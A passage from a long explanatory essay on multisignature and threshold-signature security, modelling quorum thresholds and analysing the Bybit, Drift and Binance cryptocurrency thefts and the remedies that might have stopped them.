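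Substituting the two formulas and finding the minimum gives τ² = 1/a − 1/b. With b = 2 and a = 1, τ is 0.71, which is close to 5-of-7. If the owner becomes better at keeping keys and a drops to 0.8, τ rises to 0.87, or about 6-of-7. If a is 1.2, τ falls to 0.58, or about 4-of-7. Engraving a backup on fire-resistant metal lowers a, and moving keys from paper to a hardware device raises b, so both justify a higher threshold. In the model, better security therefore calls for a higher threshold, which surprises people who expect safer keys to make a low one acceptable.

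The formula shows little more than the direction in which to move the threshold. Even at the optimum in the first example, the owner loses 44% of the funds on average, so the curves do not describe a wallet anyone would use. The model also ignores the number of keys. With the 5% figures, the risk of theft is 0.73% for 2-of-3 and 0.009% for 4-of-6, although both require the same fraction of keys. The model treats a lockout as equal to a theft, which is right for bitcoin that nobody can recover but not for an election that voters can repeat.

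A reader of the forum post on the analysis objected that p and q cannot be independent, since both describe access to the same keys. The analysts agreed and left the correlation to future work.

They also let the threshold change over time. A Bitcoin wallet can combine a signing rule with a timelock, which stops the network from accepting signatures under that rule before a certain date. The owner might need three of three keys for the first year and any two after that, so that losing one key does not lock the wallet for ever. If owner and attacker both lose access over time, the best threshold falls from one stage to the next. If the attacker instead learns more each time the owner signs, and learns fast enough, the threshold should rise.

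A threshold that falls over time would not have saved the IACR's first vote. The Bitcoin network checks the date before it accepts a signature, but no one checks the date when trustees decrypt ballots, so two trustees able to decrypt them in December could also have done so in October.

### Requiring approval from different groups

If a rule only counts holders, an organisation with enough of them can form a quorum alone. A grouped rule prevents this by requiring, say, two of three holders from one body and one of two from another. The root zone key works this way, since three officers cannot use it without PTI staff.

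Weighted votes, like the extra shares in Shamir's company, cannot produce this rule. Suppose each member of the three-person body has weight A and each member of the two-person body has weight B. Two members of the first body and one of the second must be enough, and three of the first must not, so B must be larger than A. But one member of the first and both of the second must not be enough, so A must be larger than B.

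Secret sharing can require the cooperation of two of the three members of one body and any one member of another. To protect the secret 5 modulo 17, a dealer picks a random number, here 12, and uses 10 as the other part, because 12 + 10 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. The dealer splits the 12 among the first body with a 2-of-3 scheme and gives a copy of the 10 to each member of the second. Neither body alone learns anything about the 5. A program that counts separate signatures can enforce the same rule by keeping two lists of keys.

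Benaloh and colleagues report that some election trustees already use a simple version. They work in pairs whose members hold the same key, so decryption needs one person from each pair. With three pairs and the 5% figures, an attacker succeeds 0.09% of the time and the group cannot decrypt 0.75% of the time.

With two bodies of three and two, the attacker needs both parts, which has a probability of 0.725% × 9.75%, or 0.07%. The group is locked out if either body is, which happens 0.97% of the time. Under an ordinary 3-of-5 rule, compromise and lockout each have a probability of 0.12%, so at first sight the grouped rule barely improves security and causes eight times as many lockouts.

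The benefit appears when members of one body can be compromised together. Suppose each body also has a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes all its keys. Under plain 3-of-5, a break-in at the larger body alone is enough, and the total risk is 1.25%. Under the grouped rule it is 0.18%. If each body also has a 1% chance of a complete outage, the quorum cannot be met 2.9% of the time under the grouped rule and 1.25% of the time under the plain one.

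Grouping is suitable when the main danger is that one organisation is corrupt, coerced or broken into, and the others can accept its power to veto. Had the Ronin bridge required two signatures from outside Sky Mavis, in addition to its five-signature threshold, Axie DAO's forgotten permission would not have been enough for the attackers. Grouping does not protect against a flaw in software that the organisations share.

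### Speed

A group can act only once the last holder needed for its quorum has answered. Suppose that each holder takes six hours on average to answer and, until they do, is equally likely to answer in any given minute. A 3-of-3 group then needs 11 hours on average, because it must wait for everyone. A 2-of-3 group needs 5 hours, and a 3-of-5 group needs only 4.7, because five people are more likely to include three quick ones. Ronin's change from 5-of-9 to 8-of-9 would raise the average from 4.5 hours to 11 if people had to answer each request. Its validators were machines that sign automatically, which is faster but removes the person who might notice something odd.

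A delay before an action takes effect inconveniences legitimate users, but it can help stop illegitimate actions if somebody checks them in time. A bridge could hold large withdrawals for a day so that any key holder could object. According to Fortune, nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days, until a user failed to withdraw money. A one-day delay would not have stopped the theft if nobody was checking the queue, because it would have expired five days before the discovery.

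How quickly authority can be revoked also matters. At Ronin, Axie DAO's permission outlasted its purpose by about three months, and slow revocation also made matters worse at Binance. If permissions expired unless renewed, the one at Ronin would have ended without anyone having to remember to revoke it. The drawback is that legitimate holders may lose access at a bad moment.

Groups can also set different thresholds for acting and for stopping. If nine holders take six hours each on average to respond, the first responds in about 40 minutes, so a freeze that any one holder can trigger comes much sooner than eight approvals would. But an attacker then needs only one key to cause an outage, and if each key has a 5% chance of being in the wrong hands, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine is. Requiring two holders for a freeze reduces that to 7%. A freeze that lapses after a few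 hours unless a larger quorum extends it limits the damage further, but the group must then reach that quorum quickly in an emergency.

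## Bybit and Drift: valid approvals obtained by deception

Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 and Drift about $285 million in April 2026. In both cases, enough of the proper key holders made valid signatures to satisfy the program that counted them, but the holders had approved something other than what they thought. As far as investigators have reported, nobody copied a signing key, whereas the thieves who robbed the Ronin bridge signed with other people's keys.

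### A routine transfer at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, held as much as $20 billion for its customers. It kept a large reserve of ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay on offline devices. The wallet used free multisignature software from Safe, whose smart contract was set to release Bybit's money only with three signatures. Signers rarely deal with the contract directly. They use Safe's website, which lists the transactions awaiting approval and passes each one to the hardware device that holds the signer's key.

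On the night of 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was at home in Singapore when he approved a transfer to another of the company's wallets, which two other executives had already signed. Half an hour later the chief financial officer telephoned to say that all the ether was gone, Zhou recalled in *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the wallet lost 401,347 ether.

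Bybit hired the security firms Sygnia and Verichains to investigate, and Safe hired Mandiant. Their findings agree on the main events. On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a software project containing hostile code, probably after being tricked into it (The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). He was one of the few people at Safe with privileged access. The intruders stole his session tokens, credentials like those taken in the KelpDAO attack, and used them to get past Safe's second login check. From 5 to 17 February (Cyber Security News, *Bybit Hack*), they worked inside Safe's Amazon Web Services account during the developer's working hours, which helped them avoid notice. On 19 February, at 15:29 UTC, they replaced one of the script files on Safe's website (Richardson, *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability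 in Safe Wallet*, 2025).

The new script acted only on transactions from two wallets, Bybit's and another that Sygnia thought belonged to the attackers, who may have used it for testing. The site therefore kept working normally for nearly everyone. Sygnia found the script on every computer that Bybit had used to sign, but found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The attackers restored the original file two minutes after the theft. Sygnia confirmed the substitution from snapshots in public web archives, as DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports.

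Each signer's screen showed the transfer Bybit intended, while the script sent a different transaction to the signing device. Once the device had signed, the script put the genuine details back beside the signature, so the next signer saw nothing odd. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted details that did not match the signature. Safe has since added a check for such mismatches.

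Rivas and colleagues show that the altered transaction moved no ether, although Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes it as changing the ether's destination. A Safe wallet keeps its money in one contract, which stores the address of a second contract containing the wallet's rules. The signers can also tell the wallet to run an outside program with full power over the wallet's own records. The altered transaction ran a program that replaced the stored address with that of the attackers' code. The wallet then followed the attackers' rules, and they could empty it without another signature from Bybit.

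### Why more signers would not have helped

According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said in a livestream that all the signers saw the same page, which showed the right address and came from Safe's real site. The three approvals therefore depended on one file. Additional signers reading that page would have had the same reason to approve.

Extra signers help only if they check the transaction somewhere other than the page. Suppose each signer has an independent 20% chance of spotting the substitution on the device. Three signers would all miss it 51% of the time, and six would all miss it 26% of the time. If every signer relies on the page alone, none of them will spot it, however many sign.

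An m-of-n rule can also let a fraudulent transaction through when one member notices the deception. Suppose each member of a 3-of-5 group has the same 20% chance of noticing, and anyone who is suspicious declines to sign. The attackers still collect three signatures 94% of the time, because the other members can make up the quorum. If all five must review the transaction before it proceeds and any of them can halt it, the attackers succeed only 33% of the time. A group that relies on its members' judgment therefore needs a way for one suspicious member to pause a transaction.

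Threshold signing would not have prevented the theft, because the attackers did not steal any keys. The three executives would have jointly signed the same altered transaction, and the signature would have shown less about who took part. Dfns, which sells wallet software, lists multi-party computation (MPC), a way to produce threshold signatures, among the fixes that other companies proposed afterwards.

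Safe's customers include the lending service Aave and the data provider Chainlink. These organisations had separate signers and keys but shared Safe's website. Michael Lewellen of the security company Blockaid told DL News that the hack "could have been far worse" if it had targeted other valuable wallets too.

### Bybit and Safe disagree over blame

Bybit announced that attackers had compromised a Safe developer's credentials and that neither forensic firm had found signs of intrusion into Bybit's own infrastructure. Safe acknowledged that a developer's machine had been compromised but said the attack had not affected its smart contracts, source code or front end, the part of the software that users see. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, complained that Safe's language was vague and asked how a developer's machine could access an account operated by Bybit.

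Safe's statement is accurate only in a narrow sense. Outside researchers found no flaw in the code Safe had written, but the file the attackers replaced was part of the website, and the signers' browsers ran whatever the server sent them. A review of source code cannot detect a later change on the server.

Bybit's critics focused on blind signing. A source told CoinDesk, according to TokenPost, that the theft would have failed if Bybit had not signed a transaction it did not fully understand. In CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*, Hasu, of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, also holds Bybit accountable, because firms should always assume a front end is compromised. Zhou has admitted that he did not check the transaction on his device before approving it. According to Four Pillars, he also said that the device showed only "a lot of code".

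That second remark weakens the case against Zhou, though not against Bybit. A signer cannot check a string of characters that means nothing to him, but the company had chosen to guard $1.5 billion with a wallet and devices that showed him one. Heise's *Biggest theft in history* reports that Zhou later told the New York Times that Bybit should have moved away from Safe. In the same interviews, Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, called Safe's product better suited to hobbyists than to exchanges. Ledger sells a competing product and made the device whose display Zhou did not read when he signed.

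CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who's to Blame* (2025) compares the dispute with one seven months earlier, when the exchange WazirX and its supplier Liminal blamed each other for a $230 million loss. Customers in these arrangements sign on a page the supplier provides, so each side can say the other should have done the checking.

### Drift: six months of acquaintance

Drift ran an exchange on the Solana blockchain where customers could trade with borrowed money. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, including who its administrator was, and any two members could approve a change. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that their decisions took effect immediately. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* adds that decisions had taken effect after a delay until 27 March 2026, when Drift moved the council to a new configuration because one member was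 changing.

Drift traces the attack to autumn 2025, when people who presented themselves as a quantitative trading firm approached its contributors at a large cryptocurrency conference. For six months they kept up a group chat, asked well-informed questions, took part in working sessions and met the contributors again at conferences in several countries. They also opened a vault on Drift and deposited more than $1 million of their own. They shared links to code and apps, as trading firms normally do. Drift suspects that one contributor let in hostile software by copying the group's code, and another by installing a test version of what the group called its wallet app. The chats and the software disappeared just as the theft began.

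Drift's investigators linked the operation, with "medium-high confidence", to the North Korean group behind the $50 million theft from Radiant Capital in October 2024. They noted that the people who came to the meetings were not North Koreans. According to SOLANA·HUB's *Drift posts recovery update* (2026), Mandiant later attributed the attack to a group it calls UNC6862, whereas Drift had named UNC4736.

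It is less clear how infected devices led to signatures. According to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, Drift said early on that it had no evidence of stolen seed phrases, from which wallets derive their keys, and that the attackers had probably obtained the approvals through social engineering. BlockSec concludes that at least two members signed after phishing or misleading requests. If the attackers also controlled the members' computers, they may have altered what was on the screen, as at Bybit. The published accounts don't describe what these members thought they were signing.

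On 11 March the attackers began to prepare a worthless token, which they traded among themselves until it had a price history near $1. On 23 March somebody created four accounts that keep signed transactions from expiring, two linked to members of Drift's council and two controlled by the attackers. A change of council on 27 March cancelled the approvals the attackers had collected, but by 30 March they again had approvals from two of the five members. BlockSec suggests that the change may have helped them, since members expect unusual signing requests at such times.

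On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attackers submitted two transactions that council members had signed earlier. The first proposed a new administrator and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and carried out the change. As administrators, the attackers made Drift accept their token as collateral at a false price and relaxed its withdrawal limits. They took the money in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. BlockSec counted $285.3 million, and Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put the loss at $295 million.

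### How a signature outlives its circumstances

A signature stays mathematically valid for as long as the key does. Most systems need a separate rule for deciding whether to still act on it. Without one, anyone could replay last year's payment order.

A Solana transaction must normally quote a recent marker from the blockchain, and the network rejects it once the marker is about 90 seconds old. This limits how long an attacker can use a signature obtained by deception. A *durable nonce*, which is unrelated to the secret nonces in FROST, replaces the marker with a number stored in a special account. The transaction then stays valid until someone changes that number, however long that takes. This suits people who sign on offline devices or in different time zones.

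The signer loses control over when the action happens. If a council member approves a transfer on Monday because the system is under repair, the approval still works on Friday, after the repair is finished. BlockSec explains that only the party with authority over the nonce account can cancel the approval, by advancing the nonce, and the signer has to realise that there is something to cancel. The Drift council members had signed long before the transactions ran, so the attackers could prepare the rest of the theft and wait for a quiet moment.

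The root zone's officers also signed months ahead during the pandemic, but every key list they signed had fixed dates, and outsiders could read it. A long-lived approval is less dangerous when its content is limited and public. The approvals at Drift gave control of the whole system to the attackers, who held them without anyone noticing.

### What you see is what you sign

Engineers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the principle that a signer's display should show exactly what the signature will cover, in a form the signer understands. A signature covers a string of bytes, but people read what a program displays from those bytes. The principle fails if the display is false or the signer cannot understand it. At Bybit, the executives trusted a readable page that showed false information, while the device displayed the true transaction as code they could not read.

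A truthful, readable display may still be incomplete. An instruction to "run the program at this address" is easy to read, but its effect depends on the program. Rivas and colleagues point out that EIP-712, the signing format Bybit's wallet used, lets a device list the main fields of a transaction in words but not decode an instruction nested inside one of them. The most important change was in the operation type field, which went from 0 to 1. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of type 1 on 14 January, so the executives could have seen the 1 and still signed.

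Security researchers had warned about this for years. Taylor Monahan, who tracks North Korean thefts, called the attack entirely predictable given the industry's habit of blind signing, according to Blockworks. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) concludes that multisignature wallets are not secure if someone can deceive the signers, and recommends checks through several independent channels.

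### Which remedies would have worked

| Remedy | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| A higher threshold | No | Probably |
| Separate computers used only for signing | No | Possibly |
| A device that displays the full transaction in words | Yes, if signers read it | Possibly |
| Recomputing the digest on another machine | Yes | Only if the attackers swapped the transaction |
| Simulation outside the supplier's website | Yes | Possibly |
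| Approvals that expire | No | Probably |
| A waiting period | Only if someone checked the queue | Probably |
| A wallet that can only send money | Yes | No |

A higher threshold would have helped Drift because its attackers had to deceive members one at a time. If each member had an independent 30% chance of falling for the deception, the attackers would deceive at least two of the five 47% of the time and at least four only 3% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, since a plausible request sent to everyone during a change of council could fool several members at once.

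On the day of the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommended that exchanges sign on isolated machines, because the attackers seemed to have broken into the signers' computers. Forensic reports later showed that those computers were clean apart from a file from Safe's own site. A new laptop used only for signing would have loaded the same file. Dedicated machines make more sense for Drift, where contributors may have opened strangers' code on devices they also used for council business.

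*Readable displays.* A hardware device with its own screen does not depend on the website, but it does depend on its maker's firmware. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the Bybit transaction on a Trezor device that supports the structured format. The device displayed fields including an unfamiliar address, an amount of zero and a long block of data. A signer who expected to move a large sum of ether could have noticed the zero and refused, but the three executives would have needed to know which fields mattered. "This replaces the wallet's controlling code" would have been a far better warning, though the device would need to decode nested instructions to give it.

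The signing device signs a digest, or hash, of the transaction. A signer can type the intended transfer into a second machine that has no connection to the supplier, compute the digest there and compare it with the one on the device. At Bybit the two digests would have differed, and the check would have stopped the theft. The second machine must work from the signer's own record of the transfer, because if it fetches the details from the supplier, the attackers may control both digests.

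Signers must also compare the whole digest, which is usually 64 characters long. If they check only the first four and last four, an attacker who can vary unimportant details of the transaction needs about 4.3 billion attempts to match those eight characters, which takes about seven minutes at ten million attempts a second. The root zone ceremony includes a similar comparison, when Verisign confirms its request by telephone, but only four times a year and in front of witnesses. Executives who approve transfers every week are more likely to start skipping characters.

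Matching digests prove only that nobody swapped the transaction, so they would not have helped a Drift member who received the real transaction with a false explanation.

A simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain and lists what would change. At Bybit it would have listed a change of controlling code and no movement of ether, provided it ran on the data the device was about to sign. A simulation on Safe's page could have shown the genuine transfer instead. Drift is harder to judge because the attackers split their action into two transactions. The second carried out a proposal that the first had yet to create, so simulating the second alone would probably have failed. A cautious member would then have refused to sign, but a trusting one might have accepted that the system was in the middle of a migration.

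An expiry date on approvals would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the attackers used the three signatures within half an hour. At Drift it would have removed the attackers' main advantage. Under Solana's ordinary 90-second limit, they would have had to submit each approval almost as soon as they obtained it. The other members could then have seen the first approval on the blockchain and objected while the attackers were still trying to get the second. Ninety seconds is too short for offline signing, but even a one-day limit would have made the approvals of 30 March useless on 1 April. The attackers might have started again, as they did after the council's move, but they would have had to deceive two members on the same day.

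*Waiting periods.* BlockSec considers a delay critical for actions such as replacing an administrator. With a one-day delay at Drift, the change would have waited in a public queue while the money was still there. The attackers could not have used the approvals they had obtained to vote against a cancellation, because those approvals covered only particular transactions. If they also controlled the devices of the two members they had deceived, they could have made new approvals, and the other three members would have had to cancel the change on their own.

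A delay helps only if someone is watching. QuillAudits, which sells security services, argues that monitoring would have flagged, days before the theft, the unusual accounts and the removal of the delay. The accounts had been publicly visible since 23 March. A delay also slows a council that needs to act quickly in a falling market. Drift could have delayed only actions that hand over control or loosen limits, and let members tighten limits or freeze withdrawals at once.

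Pandit's argument that a 24-hour delay on large transfers could have stopped the Bybit theft is less convincing. Bybit's staff would have expected the money to take a day to arrive, so its absence would not have alarmed them, and a glance at Safe's page could have reassured them. To notice the theft, they would have needed to check the queue without relying on that page. A delay on changes to the wallet's controlling code would have been more useful, because such changes should be so rare that any one in the queue would deserve a telephone call.

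Rivas and colleagues suggest a wallet that can only send ether and tokens, which was all Bybit needed. The contract would have rejected the altered transaction even with all three executives' approval, because it would have had no function for running outside programs. This is the most dependable remedy for Bybit, since it works even when every signer fails. Drift could not have restricted its council's powers as tightly, because someone had to be able to adjust the exchange's settings.

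Another option is to check transactions automatically against written rules, such as a rule that the cold wallet may pay only certain addresses. Bybit already had software that looked for irregular withdrawals, but Oded Vanunu of Check Point, one of Barda's co-authors, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that such systems struggle when an attacker gains access through deception, because the transactions can look normal. With a fixed list of permitted actions, the check only has to detect that a transaction is not on the list.

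The check must also be impossible to skip. Rivas and colleagues found that the attackers sent the signed transaction to Ethereum themselves, which was possible because Safe's contract accepts a transaction from anyone who has enough signatures. A check that Bybit's staff ran before sending would therefore have had no effect, and the contract would have had to require the checker's signature in addition to the other three. Blockaid sells such a co-signer and claims in *$285M Gone* that it could have protected Drift. That is plausible if the council's contract had required the co-signer's signature as well as those of any two members. If the co-signer had only been a sixth member under the same two-signature rule, the signatures of the two deceived members would still have been enough.

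## Binance: valid signatures that no person had approved

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. No person approved the transfers, unlike at Bybit and Drift, where signers had approved something other than what they thought. Binance had divided its wallet keys among several parties by multiparty computation (MPC), and its machines signed what the thieves requested.

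### From a coding tool to the signing service

Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the intrusion began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team was looking for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

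In September they approached another engineer through a real job site. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) describes two interviews, the second with someone posing as the chief executive of a company that did not exist. The engineer then downloaded a programming exercise to his work computer, as instructed, and the exercise installed malware that security software did not recognise.

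On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Binance has not explained which feature of the tool the attackers abused. On one of the engineers' computers, the attackers found a stored token that let anyone who had it start new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they started a program of their own, which gave them access to the systems that sign for Binance's wallets.

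Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) gives a timeline of the theft. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, the thieves sent 233 million XRP out of five wallets, leaving only the minimum balance in each. At 20:20 they took 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion, from a Bitcoin wallet. Four minutes later they emptied a large Ethereum wallet known as Binance 14. Most of the money was gone within about 20 minutes, though smaller transfers continued until nearly midnight.

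### Frozen money and disputed blame

The companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them at any address. Tether and Circle did so within about 40 minutes of the main Ethereum theft, according to Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026). The cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs puts the frozen total at about $2.7 billion in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). Binance's figure is $2.85 billion, including money it intercepted. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether this way, so the thieves hurried to exchange their digital dollars for ether. They accepted prices up to 26% worse than the market's, according to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026). TRM estimates that they still hold about $2.4 billion. Binance promised to cover the loss and had replaced 98% of the stolen assets by 3 November.

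On 31 October the FBI blamed North Korea and named TraderTraitor, its label for the group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI did not establish how the thieves got in, and that the shared label does not prove that the same people carried out both thefts. The blockchain analysis firms TRM, Chainalysis and Elliptic had already pointed to North Korean groups. Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea". On 2 November Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

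### Why the thieves probably never had the keys

Binance announced early on that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key. The company had an interest in that finding, but TRM's analysis of the blockchains supports it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Binance Hack Explained*, TRM found that wallets on ten blockchains, with different types of key and different signing schemes, all produced valid signatures for the thieves within about half an hour. Stealing the keys would have required a quorum of shares for each divided key, whereas sending requests to the signing system would have required access only to that system. TRM considers access to the signing system the most likely explanation.

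The way the thieves emptied Binance 14 also fits. Since May 2025, an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702 has let an account's owner sign a permission for a program to act for the account. The permission must include the account's current transaction count. Binance 14 makes payments so often that the thieves could not predict the count, so they obtained 50 permissions with different values and submitted them together, as Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* explains. Once one of them matched, the thieves' program could move everything in the wallet.

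Protos considers the permission mainly a convenience, since the thieves could already obtain the wallet's signature and used ordinary transfers elsewhere. But the permission also kept working after they lost access to the signing service, which would have mattered much less if they had copied the key and could sign at any time.

### Cancelling the permission

Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* explains that Binance suspended withdrawals and switched off its wallet services, but the permission was already on the blockchain and did not depend on them. Only a new signature from the same wallet could cancel it. Mynavi News reports that Binance could not sign immediately because, with MPC, there was no single private key to sign with. Staff had to devise a special procedure, and they cancelled the permission at 00:10 UTC, almost four hours after the thieves submitted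 it. Meanwhile, the thieves' program repeatedly swept out new deposits.

A person with the whole key could have signed the cancellation on any clean computer, but Binance needed several machines to work together to produce an unusual kind of message while it was still finding out which of its systems it could trust. A lower threshold for emergency stops would not have solved this, because Ethereum accepts a cancellation only if it is signed with the wallet's own key.

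Binance could have rehearsed the procedure. It could even have used the thieves' method, signing cancellations for a range of future transaction counts and storing them offline. Staff would have had to replace them constantly as the count rose, but a thief could have done little with a stolen cancellation.

### What a quorum signature proves

The unforgeability proof for a scheme such as FROST supports two conclusions about a valid signature: at least m shares went into it, and nobody has changed the message since. People often infer much more from an approval, and each of these inferences can be false:

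| Inference from a valid quorum signature | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| A person was present | Binance's machines signed automatically |
| The holders understood the message | A false web page deceived Bybit's executives |
| The holders still agreed when the action happened | Drift's attackers used approvals they had obtained earlier |
| Each holder controlled their own key | Sky Mavis could still sign for Axie DAO |
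| The holders were willing | A signature made under threat looks the same |

Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier asked "Who is using my key?" in *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000), an essay on the certificates that tie public keys to names. They pointed out that most people keep keys on ordinary computers, where a virus can use them, and that a tamper-resistant device still signs what an infected computer sends it. The same thing happened at Binance on the scale of a whole company, and dividing the key did not help because the thieves were sending the signing requests.

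Ellison and Schneier also objected to laws in Utah and Washington that held people responsible for anything signed with their certified key, no matter who used it. They preferred the rule for credit card orders by post or telephone, where a customer can dispute a charge and the merchant must prove that the customer made it. Under laws like those in Utah and Washington, an intruder's request could leave every key holder in a quorum liable for an action none of them knew about.

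Holders can also give up control deliberately. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can keep a key that even the computer's owner cannot read. *Complete Knowledge* (2023), by Mahimna Kelkar, Kushal Babel and colleagues, calls a key "encumbered" if its supposed owner can use it only under conditions that such hardware or a joint computation enforces. *Liquefaction* (2024), by James Austgen and colleagues, describes a wallet that works this way and lets people rent out an account.

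Suppose a member of a 3-of-5 group puts her share in a sealed program that signs anything a buyer submits for one month. Her share never leaves the hardware, so schemes for tracing stolen shares may have nothing to trace. If two other members do the same, the buyer has a quorum, even when the three sellers never spoke to each other. FROST's key generation requires each holder to prove that they know their own secret, but a sealed program could produce that proof too.

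Kelkar and colleagues propose a stronger proof, which shows that the holder can use the secret without restriction. This helps against vote-selling, because the buyer risks that a seller with an unrestricted copy of the key will vote the other way first. It does less for approvals, because a holder can keep an unrestricted copy of her share and put a second copy in a sealed program that sells signatures. The proof also conflicts with using an HSM, which is supposed to stop the holder from copying the key.

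### Proof that a person is present

Some signing devices require a touch before they sign. Security keys that follow the FIDO standards, which people mostly use to log in to websites, record in the signed data whether somebody touched the device and whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint. A program that receives the signature can reject it if either confirmation is missing, and an intruder who controls only the computer cannot add one.

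An exchange cannot have a person approve every payment. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, reports that one wallet, Binance 14, has made 18.9 million outgoing transactions, and that exchanges let such wallets pay without human involvement so that customers get their money quickly. At ten seconds per transaction, one person working full-time would need about 26 years to check them all.

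Binance could instead have required a touch to start any new program with access to the signing system, which should happen far less often. The token that the thieves found on the engineer's computer would then have been useless on its own. But they had nine days and control of his computer, so they could have waited until he next started a legitimate program and substituted theirs as he touched the device. A security key without a screen would not have shown him the difference. Requiring a second engineer's touch would have added less protection than it seems, because the thieves controlled two wallet engineers' computers.

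Threshold signing removes both the signers' identities and the marks showing that people were present. A verifier who wants that evidence must check the signers' separate signatures, or trust that the machines holding the key shares did so. A fingerprint is evidence of who was there, but the device cannot detect whether somebody was threatening that person.

### Limits enforced by the signer

An exchange's signing system normally checks each request against company policy before signing, according to Crypto Valley Journal. The thieves' transactions did not go through Binance's ordinary withdrawal process. This suggests that at least some of the checks were part of that process and did not apply to requests that reached the signing service another way. A safer design has every machine that holds a share apply the rules itself and refuse to compute its part of the signature if a request breaks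 them.

The simplest such rule is a limit on the total amount per hour. After Binance reopened withdrawals on 1 November, customers took out $4.65 billion in the first nine and a half hours, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). That is about $490 million an hour, when many customers were anxious to withdraw. A limit of $500 million an hour would have allowed that average rate, though not every peak, and would have limited the thieves to about $2 billion in four hours. Stopping the signing service sooner would have reduced the loss further.

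Thieves can exceed the limit if each machine counts only the payments it has signed itself. If each machine in a 2-of-3 group can sign for $100 million an hour, the thieves can send $50 million through each of the three possible pairs. Each machine has then signed for $100 million, but $150 million has left. In general, an m-of-n group can pay out up to n/m times the limit. If the thieves also control c of the machines, where c is less than m, and those machines ignore the limit, the maximum rises to (n − c)/(m − c) times the limit, or three times for a 3-of-5 group with two corrupt machines. The group must either set the limit lower to allow for this or have the machines agree on a common count before they sign.

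A limit on amounts would also have missed the permissions that the thieves used on Binance 14. Those permissions transferred no money themselves, so the machines could have signed all 50 without reaching the limit. The program on the blockchain could then have emptied the wallet without another signature. The machines therefore also need a restriction like that of the send-only wallet suggested after the Bybit theft. Ordinary payments would be enough for most of what a withdrawal wallet does.

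Anyone who can edit the rules can remove the limit. In the 2025 theft from the exchange BigONE, the attackers changed the logic of the central system that approved transactions and stole money on five blockchains without taking any private keys (Halborn, 2025). At a company like Binance, a token that lets somebody start programs on the servers might also let them replace the program that enforces the limit. A different group of people should therefore control changes to the rules, and any increase in the limit should take effect only after a delay.

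Patient thieves can still stay below the limit. At $10 million a day, they would take $1 billion in 100 days. To catch them, the exchange would have to regularly compare its payments with its customers' requests, using records that the thieves cannot alter.

### A separate channel for approval

Before signing, each machine in the quorum could also require a signature on the exact transaction from a device that has no connection to the requesting service. The European Union's standards for online payments similarly require the code that authenticates a payment to be tied to its amount and payee, so a thief cannot use the code to approve a different payment.

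The customer is the obvious person to approve a withdrawal from an exchange. If customers signed requests on their own phones and every share-holding machine checked those signatures, an intruder inside the exchange could not invent a withdrawal. The machines could check millions of requests without involving staff. But the intruder might alter the exchange's records to show a large balance in their own account, then sign a valid request to withdraw it. They might also register a new phone under a customer's name. The machines would therefore need independent evidence of both the balance and the customer's key.

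Transfers between the exchange's own wallets have no customer to approve them, so staff would have to. These transfers are less frequent and can wait. Keeping the second channel separate is difficult in practice. Binance's attackers had learned the roles of people on the wallet team by June, and by 20 October they controlled three employees' computers. If an approver's phone uses the same cloud account as her laptop, an intruder may be able to reach both. Even on a clean phone, she can't judge whether a payment is legitimate from the amount and address alone. She also has to know why it is due, from a source other than the system that requested it.

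## THORChain, Liquid and Chainflip: threshold systems breached in 2026

THORChain, Liquid and Chainflip spread control of their money among many separate operators, unlike Binance, whose own machines signed the thieves' transactions. Thieves still took about $10.7 million from THORChain in May 2026, $320 million from Liquid in September and $12 million from Chainflip in November. Nobody has reported that the thieves broke into enough operators to make up a quorum.

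### THORChain: one participant recovers a whole key

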